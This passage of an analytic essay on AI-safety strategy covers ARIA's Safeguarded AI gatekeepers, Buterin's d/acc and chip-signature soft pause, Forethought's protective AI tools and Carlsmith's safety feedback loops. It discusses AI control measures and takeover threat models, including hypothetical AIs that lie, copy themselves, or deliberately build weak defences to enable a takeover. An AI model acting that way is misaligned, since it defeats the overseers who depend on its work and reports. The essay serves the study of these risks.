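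Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and said this might affect his views. This conflict of interest is most relevant to his play about a careful AI company. He argued that such a company could set a good example and, with a lead of several months, use its AI for a huge amount of safety research. He also called this the trickiest of the four plays, with the largest downside, because a company that gets it wrong can do almost unlimited harm.

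### From pivotal process to government programme

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, turned the pivotal process into a technical proposal. His idea, which he set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022, was for a coalition to build one AI whose behaviour people could prove safe before using it. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), give its aim as to "ethically end the acute risk period". Dalrymple proofread their account, which goes as follows:

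1. AI systems close to human level turn scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world, and people check it line by line.
2. Other AI systems help the parties state, in the same formal language, what must not happen.
3. A new AI trains inside the model, and a program tries to prove that it will respect those limits with high enough probability. If several candidates pass, a bargaining procedure chooses among them.
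4. The chosen AI works in the real world for a limited time, after which people can start again.

The limits needn't capture everything people value. Dalrymple compared this to protecting your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, which you can do without understanding music. He was optimistic about finding limits that would be adequate for a few weeks. But he suggested that the coalition might let the AI run for decades, and Kolly and Segerie warn that a partial specification could be risky over that long a period.

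The parties would also choose which pivotal process the AI should carry out, such as "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". Critch meant a process in which separate institutions each do part of the work, whereas in Dalrymple's plan many parties decide and then a single AI system acts. One of the two explainers later praised Dalrymple's plan as the only one that could produce an AI capable of a "true pivotal act". Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts also reappeared in terms of pivotal processes. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the problem that pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities, repeating it from a list that Dalrymple published in August 2023.

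Kolly and Segerie estimated that the plan would require the major laboratories to stop building larger models for at least a year and an international consortium to exist by 2029. Dalrymple believed that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reader doubted that anyone could use the method to prove even a robot factory safe. Dalrymple expected that if the technical assumptions were wrong, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

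Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, then hired Dalrymple to run a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* gives its budget. The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI-built system that lets another AI operate only with a proof that it meets a stated safety limit. A sample limit given by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, amounts to this:

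P(the AI's control harms someone whom inaction would not have harmed) < 1/10,000

Ordinary testing covers a finite list of situations. Dalrymple wanted proofs that hold for every starting condition in an infinite family, though such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes.

The programme's most ambitious aim was an agreement among AI developers. Dalrymple thought that if gatekeepers could protect humanity from rogue AIs within fifteen years, and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way, the leading players could agree to use powerful AI only in this form. Each could check certificates from the others' systems. Keeping the agreement would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by breaking it alone.

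An example with made-up numbers shows why the delay and the dividends matter. Suppose two developers each value winning a race to AGI at 100, and racing carries a 50% risk of a catastrophe worth 0 to both. A developer that races alone is sure to win if there is no catastrophe, so it expects 50, while the one that holds back gets 0. If both race, each expects 25. If both use gatekeepers, each gets 60 after allowing for the delay, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. But both racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 25. If a longer delay cuts the 60 to 45, racing alone becomes the better choice and the agreement collapses. It also collapses if one developer believes the risk is only 10%, because that developer expects 90 from racing alone.

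The programme has since given up on this agreement as its main route, and the reasons given are practical rather than reputational. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

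The £18 million set aside for training AI went to open-source tools that let AI systems write software and prove it correct. Cybersecurity is the first priority, and one candidate demonstration is a provably correct firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that such proofs work on a small scale. In an earlier American programme, a provably correct operating-system core withstood sustained attack by testers, including aboard a crewed helicopter. Proving large systems correct has been too laborious, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that before the programme ends in late 2027.

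The programme's 2024 aim already included resilience, so its purpose was not new when the plan changed. The programme kept the defences but stopped relying on the agreement that would have bound other developers.

### The six questions

| Question | Critch's pivotal process | Karnofsky's playbook | Safeguarded AI, 2024 | Safeguarded AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Many states and companies | Careful companies, then governments | Researchers, then the leading AI players | Researchers and anyone who adopts their tools |
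| What must the AI be able to do? | Critch doesn't specify, but something must detect rogue AI everywhere | Help with safety research and monitoring at about human level | Model real systems and find proofs about them | Write software and prove it correct |
| What does the plan do to other developers? | Disables equipment that seems to run rogue AI | Sets standards and may enforce them by force | Binds them by agreement to use gatekeepers | Leaves them alone |
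| Do they consent? | Those who take part do | Early signatories do; foreign developers may not | Yes | There is nothing to consent to |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Only if the others can reach its equipment | Only if a government can coerce it | Only if defences can contain its AI | Partly, for systems that the tools protect |
| What counts as success? | Humanity moves to a safer path | Better odds of avoiding catastrophe | An acceptable level of risk within fifteen years | Critical systems that are much harder to attack |

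Christiano's three ways do not fit exactly into any of these columns. They require neither an agreement nor a single actor, and any reduction in risk counts as success. A developer that does not take part can still build what it likes, and the outcome depends on how much damage its AI can do when aligned systems are already in use.

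## Defensive acceleration

The Safeguarded AI programme turned to defences once an agreement among developers looked unlikely. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, instead started with defences in November 2023. Fourteen months later, he also described a way to stop most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

### The essay of November 2023

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress, driven by markets. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a ten-year delay is very costly. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as the speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't find the right direction by itself. He called his position d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for several words:

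- *Defence*: the technology makes it easier to protect people than to attack them.
- *Decentralisation*: the protection doesn't depend on a large central authority.
- *Democracy*: a small elite doesn't get to decide for everyone else.
- *Differential*: some technologies should arrive sooner than others, as in Bostrom's differential technological development.

Buterin thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. Switzerland leaves many decisions to its cantons and to referendums, and he credits its survival partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. The stateless highland societies of Zomia, in Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain. He contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppe, where people were less free. These examples are hand-picked, and mountains have also sheltered warlords.

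Buterin's other argument is that defences reduce the need for groups to punish people. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after people who spread a disease, and if the internet is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. This matters because he thinks decentralised groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, which is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. He drew this conclusion from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds public projects in the Ethereum community. It let people signal that a project was good but not that it was bad, and many people hated his proposal to let anyone pay $1 to take money away from a project.

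He named four fields:

- *Large-scale physical defence* includes missile shields, but Buterin put more weight on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- *Biological defence* includes air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs, cheap tests, and vaccines that local laboratories can make.
- *Cyber defence* includes secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
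- *Information defence* includes prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on Twitter that shows corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

The last two differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Someone who empties a stranger's digital wallet is clearly a thief, but people argue about what counts as misinformation. Buterin admitted stretching the word "defence" to cover some of the information tools, because they mainly help well-meaning people agree.

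### Between e/acc and a halt

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to progress as fast as possible. Buterin shared its complaint that regulators delay life-saving drugs. He was uneasy about its enthusiasm for military technology, because he thought that enthusiasm made sense only if the strongest power would always be one of the good guys.

Buterin also took seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone, but he disliked most plans for preventing it because they gave a small group "extreme and opaque power". He included the pivotal act among the ideas that lead to a minimal world government run through AI. As evidence that people would reject such a government, he cited nine polls he had run on social media, which asked whether people would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI for a decade or see it delayed by a decade for everyone. Delay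 won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and self-selected, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few companies to do it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) described Buterin's position as a synthesis of ideas often thought to conflict.

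Buterin described d/acc to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, as "a re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He described it to accelerationists as a subspecies of e/acc. He expected it to appeal to AI developers because it gave them something to build, while the safety movement mostly told them to stop. The new emphasis also changes the substance of the idea. In 2002 Bostrom had welcomed military advances by countries he considered responsible, whereas d/acc is meant to work without assuming that the right people are in charge.

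Buterin conceded that his four fields didn't deal with superintelligence. A common proposal is for many AIs of similar strength to keep one another in check, but he doubted that the balance would last. In Ethereum's own network, it had taken deliberate effort to reduce the most popular software's share from over 70% to under 45%. He preferred to bring people and machines closer together, first through tools that take human input at every step, such as Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, then through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually by uploading minds. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government could find every small group with a few graphics processors. He therefore accepted that other developers were a problem, but he proposed no way to hold them back while human enhancement caught up.

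### def/acc and the question of who pays

In 2024 Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of ARIA, took up the idea under the name def/acc. He kept the preference for defence but did not require decentralisation and democracy. Entrepreneur First built a programme around def/acc for people who wanted to found defensive companies. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, participants received a stipend for twelve weeks, with the option of a $250,000 investment.

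Different projects would qualify under the two versions. A company that sells secret intrusion-detection software to one government could qualify as def/acc, but it would fail Buterin's test because the public can't inspect the software and outsiders can't use it. Balvi, a fund set up with a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall to support work on airborne disease, requires everything it pays for to be open source.

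Investors also need companies that can charge somebody. Clean indoor air protects people who never paid for it, and anyone can copy an open vaccine design. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin acknowledged that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, and that the leading projects in most of his fields were proprietary. He proposes finding better ways to fund public goods. In his latest scheme, jurors compare pairs of projects by how much each contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other comparisons. It is easier to raise money for def/acc, but it leaves out defences that nobody will buy.

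### Liability and the soft pause

AI safety researchers made the criticism Buterin found most compelling. They said his plan might be fine if strong AI were 50 years away. But if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there wouldn't be time to build the defences, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In January 2025 he proposed two stronger measures.

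The first was legal liability for harm. He thought it was best to hold users liable, because they decide what an AI does and would then prefer tools that stay under their control. Since some users are anonymous or couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider liability for deployers, who offer AI as a service, and for developers, who build it. A less familiar proposal was to hold liable the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give a hospital or a laboratory a strong reason to secure its computers.

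Liability also avoids a weakness that Buterin saw in SB-1047, a Californian bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. But armies, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, are hard to sue, and nobody could sue after a disaster that left no survivors.

The second measure was a "soft pause", which Buterin said he would choose if he became convinced that liability was not enough. It would cut the computing power available worldwide by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Governments could do this by registering AI hardware and checking where it is. Buterin also described a version that relies on cryptography:

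1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. They leave consumer devices alone.
2. To keep running, the hardware needs new digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies can't keep one country's data centres running while they shut down another's.
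4. In an emergency, a body stops signing, and within about a week the machines stop.

The target is below 100% so that nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or use harsh measures against small countries that refuse. In a hypothetical example, a developer that could train a dangerous system in three months would need thirty months with a tenth of the computing power, and twenty-five years with a hundredth. Better software would shorten these delays by reducing the computation needed. At the rate Ngo cited, a 44-fold saving in seven years, the computation needed for a fixed task falls roughly threefold in two years, so by the end of a two-year pause a tenfold cut in hardware would have the effect of a little over a threefold cut.

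The scheme doesn't cover chips already in use, which lack the secure part, and a country that makes its own chips can leave it out. If that country has a large stock of them, a pause would slow other developers but not the one it is most important to slow. And since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could switch off the world's AI data centres by withholding its signature, even for a bad reason. Buterin thought that merely having the switch would do developers little harm, but that depends on who holds it. D/acc was also supposed to make people less dependent on such institutions.

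Buterin included the switch to give people time to improve computer security and protection against disease. He called both measures "temporary stopgaps" because what a supercomputer can do today, a laptop can probably do five years later. The defences would therefore have to be ready by the time dangerous AI no longer needed a data centre. During the pause, the switch would affect other developers much as burning their GPUs would in Yudkowsky's example, except that the machines would survive. The two plans differ more in who decides and whom the decision binds. Buterin contrasted his proposal with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin wrote that if the world has to limit people, it should limit everyone equally.

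### Whether defence can hold

The main objection to defensive acceleration predates the term. In October 2022, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was pessimistic that careful people with well-behaved AGIs could protect everyone from somebody else's dangerous one. He argued that destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and that an out-of-control AGI can steal, lie and copy itself, while a well-behaved one obeys the law and waits for its owners' permission. Those owners might refuse to take the drastic steps a successful defence required.

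Even a very good defence may not be good enough. Suppose a society has 100 independent weaknesses, any one of which would let an AI cause a catastrophe, and it closes each with probability 99%. The chance that it closes all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of closing them all, it would have to close each with probability of about 99.99%. This figure depends on the number of weaknesses, so a defender that doesn't know the number can't work out how reliable its defences need to be.

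The result changes if an attacker has to get past more than one safeguard. Suppose each of the 100 weaknesses has a second, independent safeguard behind it that also fails 1% of the time. Each route then has a one in 10,000 chance of being open, and the chance that all are closed rises to 99%. This figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the second safeguard runs the same software as the first, one flaw may compromise both, and a clever attacker will look for such flaws.

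Some defences only have to work on average. In a story Buterin sets in 2042, a new virus appears in a city that already filters its air. About 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. That is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies out. Biological defence can therefore tolerate far more failure than the 100-weakness example suggests, at least against a single virus. A superintelligence could release several at once, or choose one that spreads in a way the filters don't stop.

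In July 2025, Buterin returned to the objection in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), a reply to the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of the scenario's endings, a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Buterin pointed out that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that it is inconsistent to give attackers such powers through AI while leaving defenders with today's technology. He accepted that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but the scenario is set in a world with more advanced technology.

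A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replied that in the AI 2027 scenario, AIs would also build the defences, and the best AIs have formed a coalition. If a vaccine or a filter would block a takeover, those AIs could supply a poor version or not invent it at all. The commenter thought Buterin's view depended on there being many independent AIs, and doubted that even hundreds of companies would produce them, since all would train on similar data with similar methods.

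This is a serious problem for Buterin because it concerns who makes the defences, which d/acc claims to get right. It is partly answered by the fact that people can check some defences without trusting their maker. Software can come with a proof of its security, as in Safeguarded AI, and Buterin counts such formal verification among the most promising tools. But nobody can check a vaccine that way, and an AI could decline to write the proof.

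Another difficulty is that a small lead may grow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. For example, if two developers are three months apart and both double their capability every three months, the leader is always twice as capable. If each developer's capability is instead inversely proportional to the time left before its own breakthrough, the leader is about 13% more capable when it has two years left, twice as capable when it has three months left, and four times as capable when it has one month left. In the worst case, Buterin said, somebody finds a sudden large improvement and uses it to find all the others first. Widely shared defences could then be out of date before most people had installed them.

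### Telling defence from attack

Defensive acceleration also requires somebody to decide which technologies are defensive. Buterin admitted that no classification will be perfect. He counted nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, and noted that a technology can have different effects over different periods. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a term people still use despite disagreeing about whether high taxes reduce freedom. In his view, doubtful cases are a reason to understand the principle better rather than abandon it.

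This reply works well enough for air filters, which are very hard to use in an attack, but less well for the research that matters most in an AI race. A system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Even a repair can help an attacker, as with the Firefox fixes that GLM 5.3 exploited. Buterin himself suspects that Covid may have come from government-funded experiments that made viruses more dangerous, and scientists defended such experiments as preparation for pandemics.

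The preference for decentralisation can make the sorting harder. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) restates Buterin's position as a preference for technology that serves defence and a preference for technology that a small group can deploy. These can conflict. A small group that can make its own vaccine is safer in an epidemic, but equipment that lets small groups do advanced biology may also help one of them start an epidemic.

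### The argument over a lead in 2026

By 2026 Buterin was applying these ideas to the AI companies. Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026) presents a podcast debate between him and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. In November he challenged the blogger Scott Alexander, whose writing he had admired since his teens.

Alexander had written against SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep open what he called Plan C, which Buterin (2026) summarizes in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, companies that care about alignment race as far ahead as they can. On the verge of dangerous superintelligence, they agree to pause among themselves and use their lead to make one AI safe, which they release at the last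 moment before the others catch up. This is close to the plan MIRI described in 2017, but with a small group of companies instead of a single careful project.

Buterin argued that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans for American dominance, because supporters of both believe they are the good side and must therefore get ahead. He classed racing as symmetric, using Alexander's own distinction between symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, and asymmetric ones such as honest debate, which favour whoever is right. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warned that if several laboratories adopt the plan, each may come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Critch had predicted much the same of laboratories that intend a pivotal act.

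Buterin's alternative was to spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a powerful model's files among several jurisdictions so that no organisation controls them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds public access to models, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

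Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. If bargaining failed, he would not ask the better side to surrender, just as he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quoted this reply and offered a different analogy, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace doubted that the government should reward the second militia. The two analogies differ over whether the better side's project is itself a danger to everyone. A superintelligence from a careful company might risk human extinction, unlike a Ukrainian victory.

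Buterin's sympathy for open-weight developers is harder to reconcile with his fear of superintelligence. Open models weaken the leading developers' monopoly and give defenders better tools. They also give every other developer, including careless ones, a system only months behind the best, and nobody can recall it after release. His 2023 suggestion would have limited this danger by banning the most advanced research and requiring openness only for what remained legal. Without a ban or a pause, more openness leaves less time to prepare defences.

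### The six questions

Defensive technology and the soft pause need separate answers, although Buterin put both under the name d/acc.

| Question | d/acc defences | def/acc companies | Soft pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Open-source developers, communities and donors | Founders and investors | Governments, chip makers and three international bodies |
| What must the AI be able to do? | Help build defences as fast as other AI improves attacks | Whatever each product requires | Nothing |
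| What does the plan do to other developers? | Protects people from what they build | Protects customers from what they build | Shuts down most of their computing, along with everyone else's |
| Do they consent? | The plan doesn't require it | The plan doesn't require it | Governments that join do; the developers may not |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Yes, unless its AI can beat the defences | Only for those who bought protection | Only if it has little uncontrolled hardware |
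| What counts as success? | Defence is easier than attack, and power stays widely spread | Attacks on society become harder, and the companies survive | People gain one or two years to prepare |

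## AI tools for existential security

Buterin wanted d/acc to protect people from many threats, including epidemics, hackers and authoritarian governments. In March 2025, two proposals focused on the largest risks and relied on AI labour to reduce them. Forethought, a research organisation, wanted people to build certain protective AI tools sooner. It took the name of its goal, existential security, from Toby Ord. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wanted developers to put as much AI labour as they could into making AI itself safe.

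### A risk that stays low

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, permanent collapse, or permanent dystopia. *What is existential security*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his description of existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

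Humanity's long-term survival depends on the risk of existential catastrophe continuing to fall, because even a small constant risk adds up. If the risk stays at 0.1% per year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. If the risk starts at 0.1% but shrinks by a hundredth of its value every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90%, because the yearly risks never add up to more than about 10%. Ord makes the same point with centuries. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, but if the risk fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

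Ord therefore distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, which means getting out of immediate danger, from protecting it, which means building lasting safeguards. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks it is realistic for risk to fall over time because some measures, such as institutions that deal with new dangers as they appear, reduce risk in many periods at once. By this standard, ending the acute risk period would preserve humanity's potential but not yet protect it.

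Forethought's paper uses Ord's term "existential security" in its title and its advice without defining it, mostly to mean reducing existential risk. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote it, thank Ord for his comments, so they presumably knew what he meant by the term. But their main argument is about whether a protective tool arrives a few months before or after a danger, which concerns immediate threats rather than lasting protection. A few of the tools they list, such as AI that helps people reflect on moral questions, could also help with lasting protection. They also warn that humanity might use commitment tools to lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. Still, they name no level of risk to aim for and don't explain what would keep the risk falling afterwards.

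### Months that change the order

Forethought starts by claiming that some AI applications would make existential risks easier to handle. It wants tools for foresight and agreement, as well as tools for particular risks, such as automated alignment research, better security for AI companies' files, and systems that stop people from ordering the DNA of a pandemic virus.

Forethought also argues that people can change when these applications arrive. Companies will build most of the valuable ones soon after they become possible, so nobody can bring one forward by decades. But the AI industry has more opportunities than people to take them, so Forethought thinks a determined effort could bring an application forward by weeks or months if it is fashionable, and perhaps by years if few customers would pay for it.

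Such small gains matter because AI is improving fast. Suppose that AI will be able to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus in month 20, and that a screening system for DNA orders will be ready in month 23. For three months, nothing stops the amateur. If a team collects the system's data early and finishes the system in month 19, there is no dangerous period. If the system was instead due in month 30, the same four-month gain shortens the dangerous period from ten months to six.

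Forethought stresses getting protection in place before the danger arrives, but shortening the unprotected period can sometimes reduce risk just as much. If each unprotected month carries a 2% chance of disaster, eliminating a three-month gap cuts the total risk from about 6% to zero. Shortening a ten-month gap to six months cuts it from about 18% to 11%, a slightly larger reduction. The order becomes decisive when disaster would follow almost immediately, for example because a company uses a dangerous AI as soon as it has trained it. A protective tool that arrives a month late would then be nearly worthless, however much time its builders had saved.

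The tool also has to be in use. If DNA suppliers took six months to install the screening system, a system finished in month 19 would protect nobody until month 25. In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob worried repeatedly about adoption. When asked what people might regret in ten years, she mentioned useful tools being delayed by legal restrictions and slow institutions, because laws and institutions take so long to change.

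Forethought recommends four ways to speed up an application:

- *Data.* Developers need examples of good work and ways to score new attempts. To train a forecaster, for instance, they need questions whose answers the model hasn't already read. Vaintrob suggests dated records of obscure events, such as developments in a very small city.
- *Scaffolding.* This is software built around a model to make it better at a task. Vaintrob recalled research by Epoch that found that scaffolding, extra training and better prompts could be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computation used for a model's main training.
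- *Compute.* As AI takes over research, the speed of progress in each field will depend more on where people spend computing power. Forethought wants to persuade AI companies and governments to spend it on protective applications early.
- *Adoption.* A tool may need a simpler interface, stronger privacy or a brand that people trust.

Forethought says people can generally use these methods without anyone else's agreement. This is true of collecting data or designing an interface. It is much less true of allocating compute, which may eventually be the most important method, because a handful of companies control most of the relevant compute and have strong commercial reasons to use it to build more powerful AI.

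"AI Tools for Existential Security" recommends that "perhaps around 30%" of the people working on existential risk focus on such applications now, and predicts that more than half could reasonably do so later. One reason is that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas in politics they tend to compete for access to the same few decision-makers. Vaintrob called the 30% "a loose number" and guessed that reaching it would take about five times as many people as were then doing this work. The figure is better read as a call for a large shift than as an estimate of the ideal share.

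### Why speed up instead of slowing down

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones because it is more cooperative and easier to do. Vaintrob accepts that some people should work on slowing down dangerous applications, and she warns that if nobody needs permission to speed things up, somebody may speed up the wrong thing. She compares the choice to climate policy, in which pollution taxes and support for clean energy both have a role, but support for clean energy has had a lot of success. That success is less encouraging for AI because cheap solar power competes with coal to supply electricity, while a good forecasting tool doesn't compete with a dangerous AI and so won't lead a company to cancel it.

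In the paper's appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe the programme as def/acc "specialized to AI" and aimed at existential security instead of the defence of society in general. They also describe it as the half of differential technological development that speeds things up, and leave the other half to others. They think it is promising to steer developers towards safer kinds of AI, such as agents whose reasoning people can read, but they leave this out of the programme. Unlike d/acc, their programme doesn't require tools to be decentralised, but they share Buterin's worry about concentrated power and warn that better coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power.

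The paper still includes restraint, but as something that developers and states might agree on, such as coordinating to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe. It lists AI systems that check whether parties are keeping a treaty, and suggests that sufficiently robust systems could even enforce some of the treaty's terms. It offers no method for dealing with a developer that refuses to sign.

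### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith had read a draft of the Forethought paper, and in his own essay he called its perspective "quite similar to my own", so the two texts aren't independent support for the same idea. Carlsmith concentrates on the danger of people losing control of AI, and he is more explicit than the paper about what has to happen to avoid it.

His starting point is a simple model of an AI developer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations*, calls the most powerful AI that a developer has built so far its "capability frontier", and the most powerful AI that it could build safely its "safety range". The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether it can:

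- *Safety progress* extends the safety range.
- *Risk evaluation* shows the developer where the danger lies.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to hold the frontier back.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave containing slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. If several explorers share the cave, even the careful ones can be poisoned when others touch the slime.

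*AI for AI safety* adds two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build stronger AI systems, which are even better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely improve the three security factors. This makes it safe to use stronger systems, which improve the factors further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

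A hypothetical example shows why he thinks human researchers alone can't keep up. Suppose a developer's frontier stands at 100 and its safety range at 120. AI labour raises the frontier by 10% a month, while human researchers add five points a month to the range. The frontier passes the range in the fourth month. If AI labour instead raises the range by 8% a month, the developer has about ten months. It is safe indefinitely only if the range grows at least as fast as the frontier, or if it can stop the frontier when the margin runs out. Carlsmith notes that stopping also partly stalls the safety loop, because it keeps stronger AI out of that loop.

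One critic in the comments asked whose frontier and whose range the model describes, since humanity's survival depends on every developer's. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple actors in the earlier essay and had deliberately kept the model simple. In that essay, he does say that one developer's caution doesn't make another cautious, and that each may take more risks for fear of falling behind. But a diagram of a single developer makes the problem look more like engineering than it is. The leading company could keep its frontier well within its range while a competitor with worse safety methods exceeded its own, much smaller range.

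### The sweet spot

The most useful time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the security factors but people's precautions still leave the systems no realistic way to disempower humanity. Under a plan built around this period, developers would reach it, stay in it as long as possible, get useful work out of their AI systems and do an enormous amount of safety research. Carlsmith's final step is the hope that things will be "a lot better after that".

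The sweet spot is also a natural place to pause. If developers can pause for only a limited time, they gain more by pausing when AI can do years of safety work in that time than by pausing earlier, when it can't. But Carlsmith himself points out that an early pause may make later ones easier, because governments and companies get practice and build the systems they need for it. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races to the edge of danger and promises to stop at the last second.

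Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts implies that the sweet spot doesn't exist, at least for any task that would end the danger, because he thinks an AI strong enough to stop the other developers is already strong enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith accepts that there may be no sweet spot, or that developers may pass through it too quickly for it to matter. But he asks less of each system than Yudkowsky does. An AI that finds flaws in software or runs alignment experiments can contribute without being able to stop other developers, and different tasks may need different levels of ability. Better precautions would also widen the sweet spot, and AI can help design them.

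Carlsmith calls the stage after the sweet spot the "spicy zone". In it, AI systems could disempower humanity, and people rely on the systems' motivations to keep them from doing so. He expects that anyone who builds superintelligence will have to enter this zone eventually. By then, developers need to know how to control AI systems' motivations as well as what the systems are able to do.

### A pivotal act by a thousand cuts

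Carlsmith's approach, like a pivotal act, begins with a powerful AI that can do useful work. But he thinks the search for one decisive action misleads people about what the world needs, and he cites Christiano's argument that no particular act has to be pivotal. A very large number of actions by many people and AI systems could make the world safe even if none made a dramatic difference alone. Carlsmith suggests calling this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He also dislikes how talk of pivotal acts tends to assume that doom is the default.

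Under capability restraint, Carlsmith lists AI systems that help companies understand the risks they are taking, negotiate agreements and make their promises verifiable. He also lists monitoring mechanisms on chips. The more forceful entries are "offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects" and direct military enforcement, in which he says AI could obviously play a role. In a footnote, he calls military enforcement one of the scariest applications of AI for AI safety and says it deserves special caution, but he attaches no such warning to the cyberattacks.

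Karnofsky's playbook also included cyber sabotage by governments, which would do to one AI project what a pivotal act would do to all of them. But Carlsmith makes it one measure among dozens and doesn't assign it to an AI company. He doesn't say who would order it or what evidence they would need. He returned to restraint at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity after joining Anthropic.

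The forceful and protective measures can also conflict. Carlsmith wants AI to make the world's computers far harder to hack, so that a rogue AI can't escape or take over other machines. He notes in another footnote that this might have some bad strategic effects, because some schemes for deterring dangerous projects depend on sabotaging them with cyberattacks. A reckless developer could use the same defences to block those attacks.

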